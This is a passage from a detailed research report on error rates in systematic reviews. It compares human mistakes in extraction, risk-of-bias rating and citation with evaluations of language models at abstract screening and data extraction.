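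Horton and colleagues found similar error rates among people with at most two years of review work and people with more than seven, though the more experienced people were mostly faster.

### What extraction errors do to the pooled result

Many of these errors change a review's combined estimate slightly, and a few reverse its direction. Of the 288 meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues could recalculate, the direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%), statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%), and the size of the effect changed by half or more in 13. Jones and colleagues reported that every error they found altered a summary result but none affected a review's conclusions. In Carroll's comparison of three reviews of the same eight studies, the pooled relative risks differed by 0.01 to 0.05.

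Reviews of harms are more vulnerable to error than these averages suggest, because serious harms are rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with two deaths in the treatment group and one in an equally large control group, which gives a relative risk of 2. If a reviewer records only one of the deaths in the treatment group, the relative risk falls to 1 and the apparent harm disappears.

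Outcomes measured on scales, such as pain or depression scores, leave more room for disagreement. Gøtzsche and colleagues recalculated 10 meta-analyses in which they had already found an error, and the pooled effect was wrong by more than 0.1 standard deviations in seven. Tendal and colleagues compared the data different people extracted from the same trials. Pairs of reviewers agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations on 53% of the trials but on only 31% of the pooled results. In one of their 10 meta-analyses, the pooled results differed by at least a full standard deviation, which would be a very large treatment effect in most fields.

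Much of this disagreement is about which result to extract. Hamilton and colleagues compared their own extraction with the original reviewers' for 40 reports and found 27 differences. Only three were errors by the original reviewers. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, seven came from reading values off graphs, seven arose because the review did not specify which of several results to use, and one had an unknown cause. A tool that picks a different but equally eligible result will count as wrong in a test against a published review, even if it copied the number correctly.

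Hamilton's team used its own data to redo 10 meta-analyses, and in eight of them the pooled estimate or the width of the confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Five still did after the team resolved the differences it could, but none of those five differed from the original in direction or statistical significance. With only 10 reviews, though, the confidence interval for the rate of such changes extends to 28%, and looking only at direction and significance misses changes in effect size that might matter to a patient.

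### Rating the risk of bias

Nobody has a list of true risk-of-bias ratings, so researchers measure whether reviewers agree with each other, which they often do not. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall rating was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Agreement was highest for the randomization process, at 0.45, and lowest for departures from the intended treatment, at 0.04 when the trial was about the effect of being assigned to a treatment. A rating took 28 minutes on average. Minozzi and colleagues describe the tool as demanding even for people with substantial expertise in systematic reviews, and call for intensive training before anyone uses it.

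The older version of Cochrane's tool did no better in one comparison. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers rated 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews and agreed on a joint rating for each. The kappa for agreement between their overall ratings and those of the Cochrane teams was 0.02. For individual items it ranged from −0.04 to 0.62, with the highest value for how the trial generated its random sequence.

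*Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* reports more encouraging results from comparing the ratings that different reviews gave to the same physical therapy trials (up to 74). Kappa was 0.82 for allocation concealment (keeping recruiters from knowing the next patient's group), 0.69 for the random sequence and 0.37 for incomplete outcome data. It was −0.04 for the blinding of participants, possibly because almost no physical therapy trial can blind its participants, and kappa can be low when nearly every rating is the same, even if raters seldom disagree. Agreement on the summary score, which combines the items, was 0.71 on a related scale from 0 to 1. A combined score can hide disagreement about any one item, whereas an overall rating of "low" or "high" may depend on a single item.

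People agree most on facts that a trial report either states or omits, such as the method of randomization, and least on whether a departure from the plan could have affected the result. So a tool that matches published RoB 2 ratings with an overall kappa of 0.2 may be doing as well as another trained person. That is a poor reason to trust the tool, because agreement that low is weak evidence that either is right.

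### Misquoting a source

Human authors also misreport the papers they cite. In this literature, a quotation is any statement that an author attributes to a source, usually in the author's own words. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations or references against the original papers. It found that 16.9% were wrong, not counting purely technical faults such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number.

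A major error means that the source does not support the statement at all. In the 1985 study that started this line of research, De Lacey and colleagues found authors claiming that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and citing papers that never mentioned it. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the author's point. For example, one author wrote of 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A secondary error means citing a paper that only repeats the finding, such as a narrative review that mentions a trial's result. Many researchers count this as an error because the cited paper does not contain the original evidence and may have misquoted the trial.

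| Type of error | Studies | Share of quotations (95% CI) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 46 | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% (5.7–10.5) | 1–38% |
| Secondary | 18 | 5.3% (3.3–8.5) | 1–36% |

These percentages are shares of all quotations, so about one in 12 quotations has no support in its source. The three types do not add up to 16.9% because not every study reported each type. The major and minor errors are the relevant ones to compare with language models' errors. If a machine-written report cites a review article for a trial's result and the review states that result, the citation would pass a test of citation correctness, but many human auditors would mark it as a secondary error.

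Earlier estimates were higher. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4% and major errors at 11.9%. Later estimates are lower at least partly because they count errors per quotation instead of per reference, so the decrease doesn't show that authors became more careful. In the studies that reported it, each reference was cited 1.56 times on average. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and 25 of those citations are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) recalculated the published figures by quotation and found a lower rate. Baethge and Jergas (2025) took a similar approach, which lowered the total for the 28 studies in their 2015 review from 25.4% to 17.0%.

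Baethge and Jergas's correction may go slightly too far. For 22 studies they knew only how many references the auditors had checked, so they estimated the number of quotations from the average. If some of those auditors had checked just one quotation per reference, the original denominator was right and the corrected rate is too low. The 22 adjusted studies have a combined error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the 24 that needed no adjustment. For major errors the rates are 6.1% and 10.5%. Baethge and Jergas think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

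They found no improvement since the 1980s or in the last 10 years. Articles in journals with a higher impact factor had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak. In a 2020 study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important for the article's message and 74% to be of intermediate importance.

The prediction intervals in the table estimate where the result of a new, similar study would fall. For errors of any type, the interval runs from 5% to 46%, so one audit can differ widely from the next. Auditors differ in how strict they are, although when two of them checked the same quotations their agreement was good, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. If an audit found errors in 12% of a language model's citations, that would not show that the model is more accurate than human authors, whose average is 16.9%. To compare them, the same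 auditors would have to check human and machine citations on the same topics, using the same definitions.

The pooled rate also describes ordinary research articles far better than it does systematic reviews, because most of the 46 studies checked original research papers. The exceptions include a 1989 study of review articles and a 2022 study of review protocols on acupuncture. Systematic reviewers often extract results in duplicate, so their results tables may be more accurate than a typical article's citations. But they write their introductions and discussions like any other author, so those sections may be no more accurate.

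### Inventing a source

Citing a paper that does not exist is much rarer than misquoting a real one. In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues scanned 2.5 million papers for invented references. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fake, spread over 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000 references, while one in 12 quotations is a major misquotation, a rate roughly 2,000 times as high.

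*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. An automated system looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the title given in the paper. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as a citation error if the paper existed under another identifier. The system's precision was 91%. If that applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 references classed as fabricated are real.

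The audit probably missed many more than that, so one in 24,000 is best read as a minimum. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the researchers checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so they could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology notes that they also did not estimate how many fabricated references the system overlooked.

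It is also an average over a period of rapid change. CIDRAP reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 from January 1 to February 18, 2026. The number of invented references rose from 4 to 57 per 10,000 papers. Given the average number of references per paper, the early 2026 rate is about one reference in 7,000. Review articles had a higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000, though this category is much broader than systematic reviews. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fake, and each fake reference was specific to the topic and named real urologists as its authors.

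The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of language models would have started to appear in the archive. Topaz and colleagues could not establish the cause from the audit, and they also mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. If AI tools caused most of the increase, the later figures partly measure uncritical use of those tools, and the 2023 rate is the better baseline for people working without them. This problem affects the misquotation studies less, because their quotations date from 1984 to 2022.

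Human authors rarely invent sources, so even one fake reference among 100 citations in a machine-written report would be far above the human rate. But they often misstate what real sources say, so a report could contain several such errors and still be no worse than a typical medical article.

### Leaving studies out

Quotation audits do not measure omission. None of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas combined counted statements that needed a citation but had none, and the two researchers did not examine whether authors chose their sources selectively.

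The clearest evidence that systematic reviews miss studies comes from a 2010 study by Ford and colleagues, which Hamilton and colleagues summarize. Ford's team repeated the study selection, extraction and calculations for eight reviews of drug treatments for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible randomized trials and had included 35 that were not eligible. The team also found 80 extraction errors. The corrections changed the pooled estimate by at least 10% in five of 16 meta-analyses and reversed its statistical significance in four.

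That is much worse than what Hamilton and colleagues found in their own 10 reviews, where correcting the data reversed nothing. Ford's reviews were older and all on one condition. Hamilton's team, unlike Ford's, also could not have noticed a trial that the original search missed, because they started from the articles that the original reviewers had either included or listed as excluded. Pieper and colleagues repeated the searches of one review, on omega-3 fatty acids in kidney disease, and screened a quarter of the records. They disputed eight of 214 screening decisions, and four of the eight were wrong exclusions.

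Omissions at these rates would make even careful reviews of the same question differ. If 100 trials are eligible and two teams each find 90, with no relation between the trials they miss, about 81 trials will be in both reviews and 99 in at least one, an overlap of only 82%. A model that also found 90, with its own unrelated misses, would differ just as much from each team's review, and a test against either review would count some of those differences as the model's errors.

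Outside systematic reviews, authors have no protocol that obliges them to cite unwelcome results. Baethge and Jergas note that authors may also prefer papers that are easy to get, already familiar to them, or published in prestigious journals. These habits can bias the evidence in an article even when every citation is accurate. Systematic reviewers who check reference lists for further studies can inherit that bias, so they have good reason to search databases and trial registers as well.

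## Screening tested against published reviews

Most tests of model screening reuse a review that people have already finished. Researchers rerun its database search or get the original records from its authors. They then give the model a prompt containing the eligibility criteria and one record's title and abstract. The model answers "include" or "exclude", and a script repeats the question for every record. The researchers score the answers against the review authors' decisions. This design takes little work because the review authors have already labeled every record.

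Tests differ in which decisions they count as correct. Some use the records that the review authors kept after reading the abstracts, and others use the much shorter list of studies in the finished review. *Sensitivity, specificity and avoidable workload of using a large language models* (Tran, Gartlehner and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on five reviews whose authors kept 1,485 of 22,666 records after reading the abstracts, but only 432 after reading the full texts. If a test uses the shorter list, a model's sensible decision to keep a vague abstract counts as a false positive whenever the full text turns out to be ineligible.

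### Twenty-three Cochrane reviews

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) report the largest test on Cochrane material in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They repeated the searches for all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library and collected 119,695 records with abstracts. They used the reviews' final lists of included studies as the reference standard. The six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

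The team chose its prompts using a development set of 800 records, containing every eligible record and 23 randomly chosen ineligible ones from each review. About 271 of the 800, or one in three, were therefore eligible, compared with about one in 440 in the full search results.

| Measure | Best of three people, 800 records | Best of six models, 800 records | Five models, 119,695 records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
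| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 100% | 75.6–100% |
| Precision | 91.1% | 92.7% | 0.4–9.6% |

The best balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the development set was also higher for the models than for the people, at 90.4% against 86.5%. But no single model achieved all of these figures. GPT-3.5 reached 100% sensitivity with a prompt that strongly favored inclusion, which considerably reduced its precision. The three people worked from the review criteria alone and were not encouraged to favor inclusion, which may be why they found a smaller share of the relevant studies than the 86.6% that single screeners found in Gartlehner's randomized trial.

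Sensitivity held up on the full set, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the development set already contained every eligible record. The team therefore measured sensitivity twice on the same studies. The full set added only ineligible records, which reduced precision to below 10%.

Sanghera and colleagues also combined screeners in pairs. In a parallel pair, a record stays in if either screener keeps it, which raises sensitivity but leaves more records to read. In a series pair, both must keep it. On the development set, 66 parallel pairs found every eligible study, and the highest precision among them was 45.8%. Every pair with that precision included GPT-3.5 with the heavily biased prompt, which had found all the eligible studies by itself, so pairing could not raise its sensitivity. A series pair of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative because it found 99.6%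 of the eligible studies, missing one, even though either model could exclude a record.

On the full set, the highest precision of any combination fell to 14.5%, and the combinations cut the number of records left to read by between 38% and 99%. The combination with the largest cut cannot have had high sensitivity. A 99.11% cut leaves about 1,065 records, and at 14.5% precision only about 154 of those would be eligible. If both figures are pooled across the reviews, that combination missed at least four in ten eligible studies.

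### Full-text screening with structured prompts

Another test with 2024 models covered full-text screening in ten reviews of prevalence, treatment benefits, diagnostic tests and prognosis. The prompt made the model reason through a fixed framework before deciding. The model's mean sensitivity was 97.5% (range 89.7% to 100%), and its mean accuracy was 93.6%. Experienced reviewers averaged 75.1% sensitivity and 92.4% accuracy. The researchers estimated that screening 7,000 articles would take people 530 hours and cost $10,000, compared with a day and $430 using the model. One of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

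The gap of 22 percentage points probably overstates the model's advantage. The comparison with people appears to cover only five of the ten reviews, so the two averages may be based on different material. The reviewers' sensitivity also ranged from 44.1% to 100%, perhaps because the criteria are hard for outsiders to apply, a problem Hamilton's team met when it repeated full-text decisions. Accuracy, which also counts wrong inclusions, was almost the same for the model and the people.

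Wrong inclusions matter more at the full-text stage because no later screening step removes them. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a GPT-4 tool, Review Copilot, with a full-text sensitivity of 97.6% across four reviews but a specificity of only 47.4%, compared with 83.6% at the abstract stage. If such a tool made the final decision, it would include more than half of the ineligible papers it screened at full text.

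### Results with 2026 models

Newer models still reject many relevant papers during screening. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 records from 24 published reviews. On average, the new models rejected 59% of the relevant papers, whereas seven older ones had rejected 49%. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 62%, and the older GPT-4o rejected 36%.

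The new models are stricter than the old ones but about as good at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept a paper, it was right 75% of the time, against 51% for GPT-4o. The Matthews correlation, which measures how closely two sets of decisions agree on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.41 for the new models and 0.43 for the old. Six of the eight new models ran at a low reasoning setting, so these figures may understate their ability. The study also had no human screeners, and some criteria depend on facts, such as the publication venue, that an abstract rarely gives. Still, Huotala and colleagues summarize a 2026 test on 1,000 Cochrane abstracts in which the sensitivity of GPT-5.1 also varied widely, from 32% to 72%.

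Results were much better in materials science. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three topics, with 200 to 440 labeled papers for each. The best model averaged 97% balanced accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest, could screen 10,000 records in about four minutes for $41. The researchers wrote the criteria and had experts apply them for this test, which avoids many of the ambiguities in published reviews. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's reported scores on lithium extraction (F1 of 0.93 and F2 of 0.90) imply a sensitivity of only about 88%. That estimate must rest on few relevant papers, since the model later found just 15 in the whole collection of 2,533.

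*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people, using a live review of how people interpret each other's gaze. The review's leader screened 1,131 records, four trained students divided the same records among themselves, and the researchers ran models on them seven times in March 2026. The leader then read the full texts and confirmed 316 eligible records. During screening, the leader had found 82.9% of these, the students 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 82.6% when it received the records in files of about 100. All three kept between 42% and 45% of the records for full-text reading.

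Cochrane's CESAR study drops a tool if the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of records it finds is below 95%. GPT-5.4 found 261 of 316 records, which gives an upper limit of about 86%, so it would be dropped. The leader and the students would also fail this rule, so matching their performance would not keep a tool in the study.

### Instructions, voting and fine-tuning

Changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's threshold for inclusion as much as changing the model. Sanghera and colleagues wrote five versions of their instructions, from no bias toward inclusion to "extreme" bias. Stronger wording made the models keep more records, so sensitivity rose and precision tended to fall. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four medical reviews and found the same trade-off, and the same prompt performed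 differently from review to review. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) had small models rate each record numerically instead of answering yes or no. A review team can then choose the cut-off after seeing how the eligible records in a pilot sample score.

Splitting the decision into separate criteria can unintentionally make a model stricter. Suppose an eligible paper must pass five criteria and the model judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, it passes all five only 77% of the time. When Huotala and colleagues calculated the final decision from the models' answers on each criterion, the models missed about 10 additional relevant papers on average, compared with when the models made the overall decision directly.

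The number of records a model receives at once also affects screening. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible records when it received files of about 100 records, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 together. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* reports that models can screen large batches without a substantial loss of performance, though the effect depends on the model. The two findings are compatible if performance drops only above a certain batch size.

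Voting helps when the combined runs make different mistakes. In the data from Figalová and colleagues, two GPT-5.4 runs with identical instructions missed 55 and 54 of the 316 eligible records. Both runs missed the same 40 records, compared with about nine expected if their misses were unrelated. The leader had nearly the same miss rate as the first GPT-5.4 run, but they shared only nine misses.

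| Pair, keeping a record if either does | Eligible records found | Records kept for full-text reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leader and students | 98.1% | 57.2% |
| Leader and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 87.3% | 48.5% |

A model can therefore replace the second of two human screeners far better than it can replace both. The comparison slightly favors the two human workflows, because a record that both rejected could count as eligible only if one of two early model runs had kept it. Huotala and colleagues found high agreement among nine models (0.83 on a chance-corrected scale) and warn that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

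Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labeled examples. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) on 315 abstracts from a single review about generative AI in computing education. The fine-tuned model found 31 of the 34 eligible records among 8,277 others. Before fine-tuning, it had kept nearly every record. However, the labeled training and test examples contained 138 eligible abstracts, so people had already identified 80% of the eligible records before the model did any useful screening.

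Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, trained a model on reasons as well as labels to screen abstracts for a review of ways to establish causes of death from interviews with relatives. A DeepSeek model screened 3,833 abstracts and wrote out its reasoning, and an expert corrected the reasoning in the 1,346 cases where the model's decision was wrong. A smaller model trained on this material missed 6 of 166 eligible records in a separate test set. The same model trained only on labels missed 15, and Claude Sonnet-5, with no special training, missed 13. Training on the uncorrected reasoning gave the same sensitivity but 325 false alarms instead of 119, so the corrections mainly reduced the number of ineligible records left to read. Each version was trained only once, and the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap.

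The next table compares how much reading these screeners save. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of records that a screener rejected, which nobody would then read in full.

| Screener | Review topic | Eligible share | Sensitivity | Records rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Software engineering | 21% | 38% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Software engineering | 21% | 64% | 74% |
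| GPT-5.4, files of 100 | Gaze | 28% | 83% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of 100 | Gaze | 28% | 84% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | Causes of death | 17% | 92% | 73% |
| Agarwal's trained model | Causes of death | 17% | 96% | 72% |
| Yamoah's trained model | Computing education | 0.4% | 91% | 86% |

Because 28% of the gaze records are eligible, a perfect screener would reject only 72% of them. Reading savings are therefore comparable only within a topic. Claude Opus 4.7 has the largest savings in the table, but about one in seven of the records it rejected was relevant.

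### Errors in the reference standard

All of these scores depend on the human decisions being correct. A team can check those decisions by re-examining every record on which the model and the review authors disagree. Tran and colleagues did so and found that the authors had wrongly rejected 97 records that GPT-3.5 had kept, while GPT-3.5 had wrongly rejected 187. Agarwal's team used a DeepSeek model in the same way. It disagreed with the experts on about 40% of 5,263 records, and the experts then reviewed those disagreements. The model also flagged 11 of 14 labels already known to be wrong.

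Rechecking only disagreements misses any eligible study that both the model and the authors rejected. It can also bias the reference standard toward the model whose disagreements were rechecked. Agarwal's trained model learned from the same DeepSeek model that had flagged labels for review, which may give it a small advantage over Claude Sonnet-5.

Figalová and colleagues faced a similar gap. They read full texts only for records that at least one of four screeners had kept, so they never checked the other 209. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of those, and on a second look two of them deserved a full reading. Every screener's true sensitivity may therefore be lower than reported.

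The headline figures from Tran's test need caution for a different reason. The preprint gives a pooled sensitivity of 97.1%, which later papers repeat. For one review, on dairy foods, it reports 99.2%, with a confidence interval of 99.0% to 99.4%. An interval that narrow would require several thousand eligible records, but all five reviews together had 1,485. The figure may instead be the share of rejected records that were rightly rejected, which is nearly always high when few records are eligible.

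### Reviews in the training data

A model's training data may have included the published review and its list of eligible studies. The model could then identify an eligible trial without applying the criteria. Cochrane published the 23 reviews in 2023, before the release of most models that Sanghera's team tested. At least nine appear from their version numbers to be updates of older reviews, whose lists had been public for longer. The team does not discuss this possibility among the study's limitations.

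One remedy is to use reviews published after the model's training data ends, as Tran and colleagues did, though the model may still have been trained on the individual trials or an earlier version of the review. A stricter approach is to run the model while the review is still in progress. In the gaze review, the models made their decisions before anyone had assessed the full texts, so their training data could not have included a published answer. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a third approach, used in a review of drugs for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The researchers developed their prompts on the original review and validated them on two later updates, which also guards against prompts that fit only the records used to write them.

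How much exposure to published reviews inflates scores is unknown. GPT-5.5 rejected 59% of the relevant papers when Huotala and colleagues tested it on the software engineering reviews, which had been public for years. Exposure alone evidently does not guarantee a high score, although it could still help with well-known medical trials.

### Balanced samples and averages

Researchers often add eligible records to a test set because a random sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity. This makes precision look far better than it would be in use. Yamoah's model had a precision of 89% on a test set in which 30% of records were eligible. On the remaining 8,277 records, of which 0.4% were eligible, precision was 2.7%, although sensitivity barely changed. Measuring precision on the complete search results, or recalculating it for a realistic share of eligible records, solves this problem.

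A more serious problem is that sensitivity varies widely between reviews. Across the nine models that Huotala and colleagues ran on all 34,528 records, the share of relevant papers missed was 18% in the best review and 85% in the worst. Results depended much more on the review than on the model, so average sensitivity is a poor guide to how well screening will work in the next review. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends publishing the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, which would let readers recalculate any measure. Those numbers need to be published for each review separately.

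A review team can also test the model on a sample of its own records, as the RAISE guidance suggests, but most reviews are too small for a convincing test. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, a model would have to find 59 out of 59 eligible records. In a random sample of 100 reviews of drug treatments that Tran and colleagues examined, a median of 36 records remained after abstract screening and 13 after full-text screening. Finding all 36 would show only that the model's sensitivity was probably above 92%, and people would have to screen every record in the review to run that test.

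## Data extraction and risk-of-bias ratings tested against human reviewers

A model that extracts data can make more kinds of errors than a screening model, which answers yes or no. It can leave a cell of the form blank when the paper reports the value, enter a wrong value, or fill in a cell that should be blank. In most tests, researchers give the model a trial's full text and a list of items to extract, then compare its answers with a human extraction. Sensitivity here is the share of required values that the model extracts correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct.

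### Accuracy by kind of item

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, had three models extract data from 58 randomized trials included in six meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopedics. The team built the reference standard from the trial reports instead of copying it from the published reviews, and two people checked it. The models first received a generic prompt and then a tailored one that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed.

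| Item and model | Sensitivity, generic prompt | Sensitivity, tailored prompt | Precision, tailored prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Study information, GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Study information, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 81% | 85% |
| Study information, Grok-3 | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| Trial quality, GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 73% | 86% |
| Trial quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 73% | 92% |
| Trial quality, Grok-3 | 76% | 78% | 95% |
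| Statistical results, GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 38% | 81% |
| Statistical results, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| Statistical results, Grok-3 | 39% | 70% | 92% |

Across all prompts, 88% of the models' errors were missing values and 10% were wrong values. Gemini also scored the answers, with each answer's source model hidden, and its scores matched human scores on 96% of a sample of 900.

Tailored prompts raised sensitivity by an average of 15 percentage points over all nine rows, although Li and colleagues describe the benefit as "up to 15%". The gain was 26 points for statistical results and less than 2 for trial quality. The generic prompt did not specify which outcomes the meta-analyses had pooled, and the reference standard contained only those outcomes, so the prompt probably caused some of the omissions. A review team's own form lists its outcomes, so the tailored results are the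 better guide to normal use.

Li and colleagues propose three levels of automation. For study information, such as the population and setting, people would only glance at items the system flags. For trial quality, the model would draft the answers and a person would review them. For statistical results, a person would have to verify the main effect estimates against the paper. These levels are based more on the harm an error could do than on the models' accuracy. With tailored prompts, all three models had lower precision on study information than on statistical results, and even Grok-3 got one in nine of its study-information answers wrong.

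The category "study information" also includes both easy and hard items. Nearly every prompt worked for titles, authors and years, but population descriptions were much harder because trial reports scatter them through the text. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a small case study on infusion pumps, AI-assisted and manual extraction agreed on 19 of 20 identifying details, all 10 study designs and 36 of 40 participant characteristics. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a similar pattern in two reviews, where agreement with human extraction was 95% and 91% for study characteristics, against 91% and 89% overall.

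Numbers are harder to extract when a trial report does not state them outright. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports that Claude made 98 errors in 1,873 items from randomized trials, and 79 of them were in numbers of participants. In about six in ten errors, Claude failed to infer something the trial report only implied.

The usual order reversed in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, where accuracy was 84% for the use of health services but only 63% for study characteristics. Costs had the most wrong values, at 25%. Accuracy may therefore depend more on how plainly a paper states an item than on the item's category. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In that review, models did better on fields with a single answer to choose than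 on fields with several, such as a study's assumptions and limitations, which took more interpretation.

For open-ended findings, researchers have to judge how much of the human answer a model captured. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit, a commercial research assistant, with human reviewers on seven variables in 20 randomized trials. Elicit's answers contradicted or departed from the human ones in only 4% of cases. But for the effects of the intervention, 95% of its answers matched only in part and gave less detail.

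### Blank cells and invented values

Another team developed an open-source system that needs no human input between the review protocol and the finished table. GPT-4o wrote the extraction instructions using the protocol and manual from a review of 290 trials of talking therapy for insomnia. The researchers then tested the system on five trials from a later search. GPT-4o extracted 61.6% of the items correctly, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, extracted 75.3% correctly. With o3, accuracy was 81.7% for text and 74.2% for numbers. The researchers concluded that the system could help a person extract text but could not replace people in extracting numbers.

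These errors differ from the ones that Li and colleagues found. The o3 system got 74.9% of the required items right and about 19% wrong, and left 6.5% blank. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its tailored prompt, left roughly 20% of the statistical results blank and got about 4% wrong. Scoring explains part of the difference. The insomnia test required numbers to match exactly, and some reference values came from correspondence with the trials' authors, so no model could have found them in the papers. The difference still matters to a person checking the table, who can see a blank cell but has to open the paper to find a wrong number.

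Five trials is also a very small sample. The published standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points for o3 measures variation across ten versions of the prompt, so it does not show how much accuracy would vary from one set of trials to another.

Asking a model again about items it left blank can lead it to invent answers. The same team requested four items at a time and then repeated the question for each blank. On ten psoriasis trials, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3%. On the insomnia trials, it lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%, because the system correctly left a cell blank only 2.8% of the time.

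The psoriasis trials, on which Claude 2 had earlier scored 96.3%, could hardly have revealed this problem. The papers lacked only 3 of the 160 items, according to Gartlehner's (2024) slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, so a system that always gave an answer would lose at most 2%. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, which compared Claude 2 with GPT-4 on these papers, also stresses that a system must read the PDF accurately before it can extract anything.

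Invented values may also be a problem in live reviews. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, Cassell, Ologunowa and colleagues (2025) tested the ISLaR 2.0 platform during a review of the cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccination. Most of the researchers worked for the drug company Merck, and they describe the platform as their own. Its extraction sensitivity was 98% but its specificity was 42%, and it was particularly weak on tables. If specificity has its usual meaning here, the platform filled in more than half of the cells that should have stayed blank.

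A low rate of invented values is also not enough, because it leaves out values the tool failed to find. Elicit advertises a "hallucination rate" of 1.0% across 5,100 data points in a randomized trial, the same as for experienced reviewers. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers 51,352 data points from a two-year program, reports a median accuracy of 100% but a median completeness of 92%, which fell to 85% in the worst case.

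Results vary so much that a single average would be misleading. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a conference abstract on studies published between January 2025 and May 2026, reports accuracies of only 37.0% to 66.7% for some tasks involving clinical trials and regulatory documents.

### Values that belong together

A meta-analysis needs complete records that link each number to the right group, outcome and analysis. If a paper reports correlations among sleep, stress and blood pressure, for example, a model could copy a value of 0.42 correctly but assign it to the wrong pair of variables.

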